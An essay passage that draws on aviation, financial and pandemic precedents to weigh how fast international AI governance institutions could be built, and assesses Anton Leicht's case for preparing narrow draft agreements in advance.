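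In civil aviation, governments prepared for a need they could see coming. In November 1944, during the Second World War, delegates from 52 countries met in Chicago and wrote a convention in about five weeks. It would create the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) once 26 countries had ratified it. ICAO explains that the delegates expected the usual delays in ratification, so they also signed an interim agreement that set up a provisional body. The *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* described this body as "of a technical and advisory nature" and gave it three years at most. By ICAO's dates, it operated from June 6, 1945, until ICAO replaced it on April 4, 1947.

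The provisional body had no power over the economics or politics of flying, but it got a lot done. *The CAA, PICAO, and the Establishment of International Aviation Standards*, a history from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how the body set up permanent working groups at its first council session and then held regional meetings, beginning in Dublin in March 1946 with procedures for the North Atlantic. In October, representatives of 60 countries came to Indianapolis to see American navigation equipment at work. The next month, the body's radio division recommended an instrument landing system and a radio beacon system as world standards, more than four months before ICAO legally existed. The Soviet Union did not join for another 23 years.

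An AI standards body that worked as fast from January 2027 would make its first major recommendations in early 2029, but it might find agreement harder. Every airline wanted its pilots to be able to land at foreign airports, so a common landing system was useful even to companies that disliked the American design. An AI company can sell its products abroad without using the same safety tests as its competitors, and may prefer to use different ones.

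The Financial Stability Board is the best example of a fast response to a crisis. In November 2008, two months after the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies called for a wider membership of the Financial Stability Forum, a group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that the G7 had founded in 1999. By April 2009 governments had turned it into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and "a broadened mandate" (BIS, *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board*, 2009). The Board began work at once, according to the Financial Stability Board (2009), although the G20 leaders endorsed its charter only in September. It did not become a legal entity until January 2013, when it registered as an association under Swiss law (Financial Stability Board, *History of the FSB*).

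The relaunch took five months, and the board then worked for nearly four years without a legal personality of its own. The crisis made the leaders want to act, but they could act so quickly only because the forum already had members, meetings and ten years of experience. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, notes that governments often fall back on existing institutions when things change unexpectedly, because this can be quicker than developing new ones. The board also can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, so it relies on national regulators to adopt them.

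The international network of government institutes that test advanced AI models is a possible counterpart to the forum. After a serious incident, governments could expand its membership and mandate within months, as the G20 did with the forum. China would still not be a member, and the network would have no right to examine a company's models.

### A crisis that did not bring a quick treaty

COVID-19 killed millions of people and closed much of the world's economy, but even a crisis of that size did not quickly produce a strong treaty on pandemics. Governments set up a negotiating body in December 2021, and it took 13 formal rounds of talks to produce a text, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. The assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but countries cannot sign it yet.

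Governments had left the hardest part of the Pandemic Agreement for an annex. The annex is meant to settle how countries share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and what they get in return when companies use these to make vaccines, tests and medicines. The agreement opens for signature only when the annex is ready, and then needs sixty ratifications to take effect. Negotiators were supposed to finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2026, but they asked for up to another year (WHO, 2026). On November 13, member states again promised to finish it by the next assembly, in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

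If they keep that promise, the text will have taken almost five and a half years, and countries will still have to ratify it. The seabed convention took eleven years to get the sixty ratifications it needed.

The negotiators disagree about who should give what, and when. African countries insist that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits are inseparable. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that they have proposed that countries or regions keep the samples and data, and that manufacturers sign a contract to share benefits before they get access. The other side argues that manufacturers may be able to get the genetic sequences anyway, an argument Pakistan's delegate rejected on behalf of the eastern Mediterranean countries.

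Urgency has also faded. In September 2026 one of the agreement's negotiators warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). That same month some delegations saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), a report from an advocacy group for developing countries. The United States won't take part. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the assembly in 2025, "we're not going to participate in that" (UN Geneva, 2025).

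AI talks could easily go the same way. Poorer countries mostly want access to AI, while many supporters of an oversight body want limits on it. Even after a disaster, governments with something to offer would want something in return. The Financial Stability Board avoided this problem because its members didn't have to divide anything valuable among themselves.

### The case for waiting with a text in the drawer

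Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* in March 2025 that governments should mostly stop trying to build institutions for AI in advance. He gives the example of the naval arms race that continued after the First World War. Circumstances rather than good arguments ended it with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more warships.

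Leicht thinks AI institutions built in advance will fail for three reasons. The most basic is that no major AI power wants one on terms the others could accept. The United States can regulate its own companies without foreign help, and inspection would expose secrets that both it and China guard closely. Other countries have little leverage over either.

Governments also disagree about how important AI is. Leicht's evidence is a US plan that sorted countries into three tiers for importing advanced chips. Foreign ministries would have fought over their countries' tiers if they had understood what was at stake, but Leicht saw little sign of such fights.

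The last reason is that opinions about AI change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The European Union's AI Act started as a technical law on a minor subject. When AI became politically important, heads of government reopened compromises officials had already settled, and the law nearly failed. This could happen more than once during treaty negotiations that take several years, because each new surprise about AI may change what governments want from the treaty.

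Leicht therefore expects narrow agreements, made in response to particular events such as a large cyberattack or an arms race that has become too expensive. Because politicians will make them in a hurry, Leicht argues that experts should prepare short texts in advance that can be used in parts. Leicht admits that treaties written under such pressure can turn out badly, citing the Treaty of Versailles. Leicht's model is the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme, though Leicht notes that it did not last.

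That deal is also a good argument for building institutions early. IAEA inspectors were able to check whether Iran was keeping its promises because the agency had almost sixty years of experience. Diplomats can write a narrow agreement in a few weeks, but they can't train inspectors or invent reliable ways to check a data centre in that time. The naval treaty was easier to verify because battleships are hard to hide.

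Waiting is also a poor plan for irreversible harm, such as the release of a dangerous open model. Leicht would presumably answer that a reactive agreement is still better than an institution that governments refuse to create, and that is hard to dispute in the case of the United States and China. But waiting for a disaster before agreeing means relying on the first one being small enough to learn from.

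Like Leicht, Winter and Bullock doubt that anyone can yet say what rules AI will need, but they expect building the capacity to govern it to take a long time. Their proposals are mainly for national governments, which can, without a treaty, train staff and arrange secure ways to share information with allies. This preparation would be equally useful whether or not a world office is ever created, so it avoids part of the disagreement.

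A provisional body could do the same work internationally. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* estimates that private US foundations granted more than $300 million to AI programmes from 2018 to 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. That third comes to roughly $17 million a year, while Brookings thinks a new AI institution needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year. The foundations could therefore afford one, although one of the paper's two authors works for a philanthropic organisation and has a professional interest in this answer. Governments created the provisional aviation body and sat on its council, so they had reason to take its recommendations seriously, whereas a privately funded institute would lack that mandate and have to persuade them from outside.

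Some draft agreements already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which Barnett co-wrote, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China carry out much the same plan that Barnett assumes. The agreement is much broader than what Leicht has in mind, since it would stop the most valuable work of the world's leading AI companies. But governments that rejected the agreement as a whole might still use the parts on verification, which a narrower deal would also need.

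### How well Leicht's premises have held up

Later events have weakened the premise about awareness most. By September 2026 AI came up in most speeches in the UN's annual debate, and twenty countries had backed the appeal to explore a new institution. Leicht's prediction that a China-led project would probably fail also looks too confident, because 38 countries have signed WAICO's agreement, though WAICO may still matter very little. Kazakhstan has signed up with both sides, so some governments seem less afraid of American disapproval than Leicht expected.

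The premise about incentives has held up much better between the United States and China, where it matters most. The United States rejects international oversight, and China hasn't offered to open its data centres. Chatham House writes that competition between the two has stalled discussions on global AI governance. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement between them.

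Chesterman reports that worries about cybersecurity led the Trump administration to arrange government checks of frontier models before release, though the scheme is voluntary and its tests are classified. So far, this roughly matches Leicht's assumption that a government worried about AI would act at home first.

The mood changed within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, the kind of moment Leicht wanted texts ready for. By the end of November, none of the appeals and declarations that followed had bound anyone. The US-China deal on AI incidents is narrow, as Leicht predicted.
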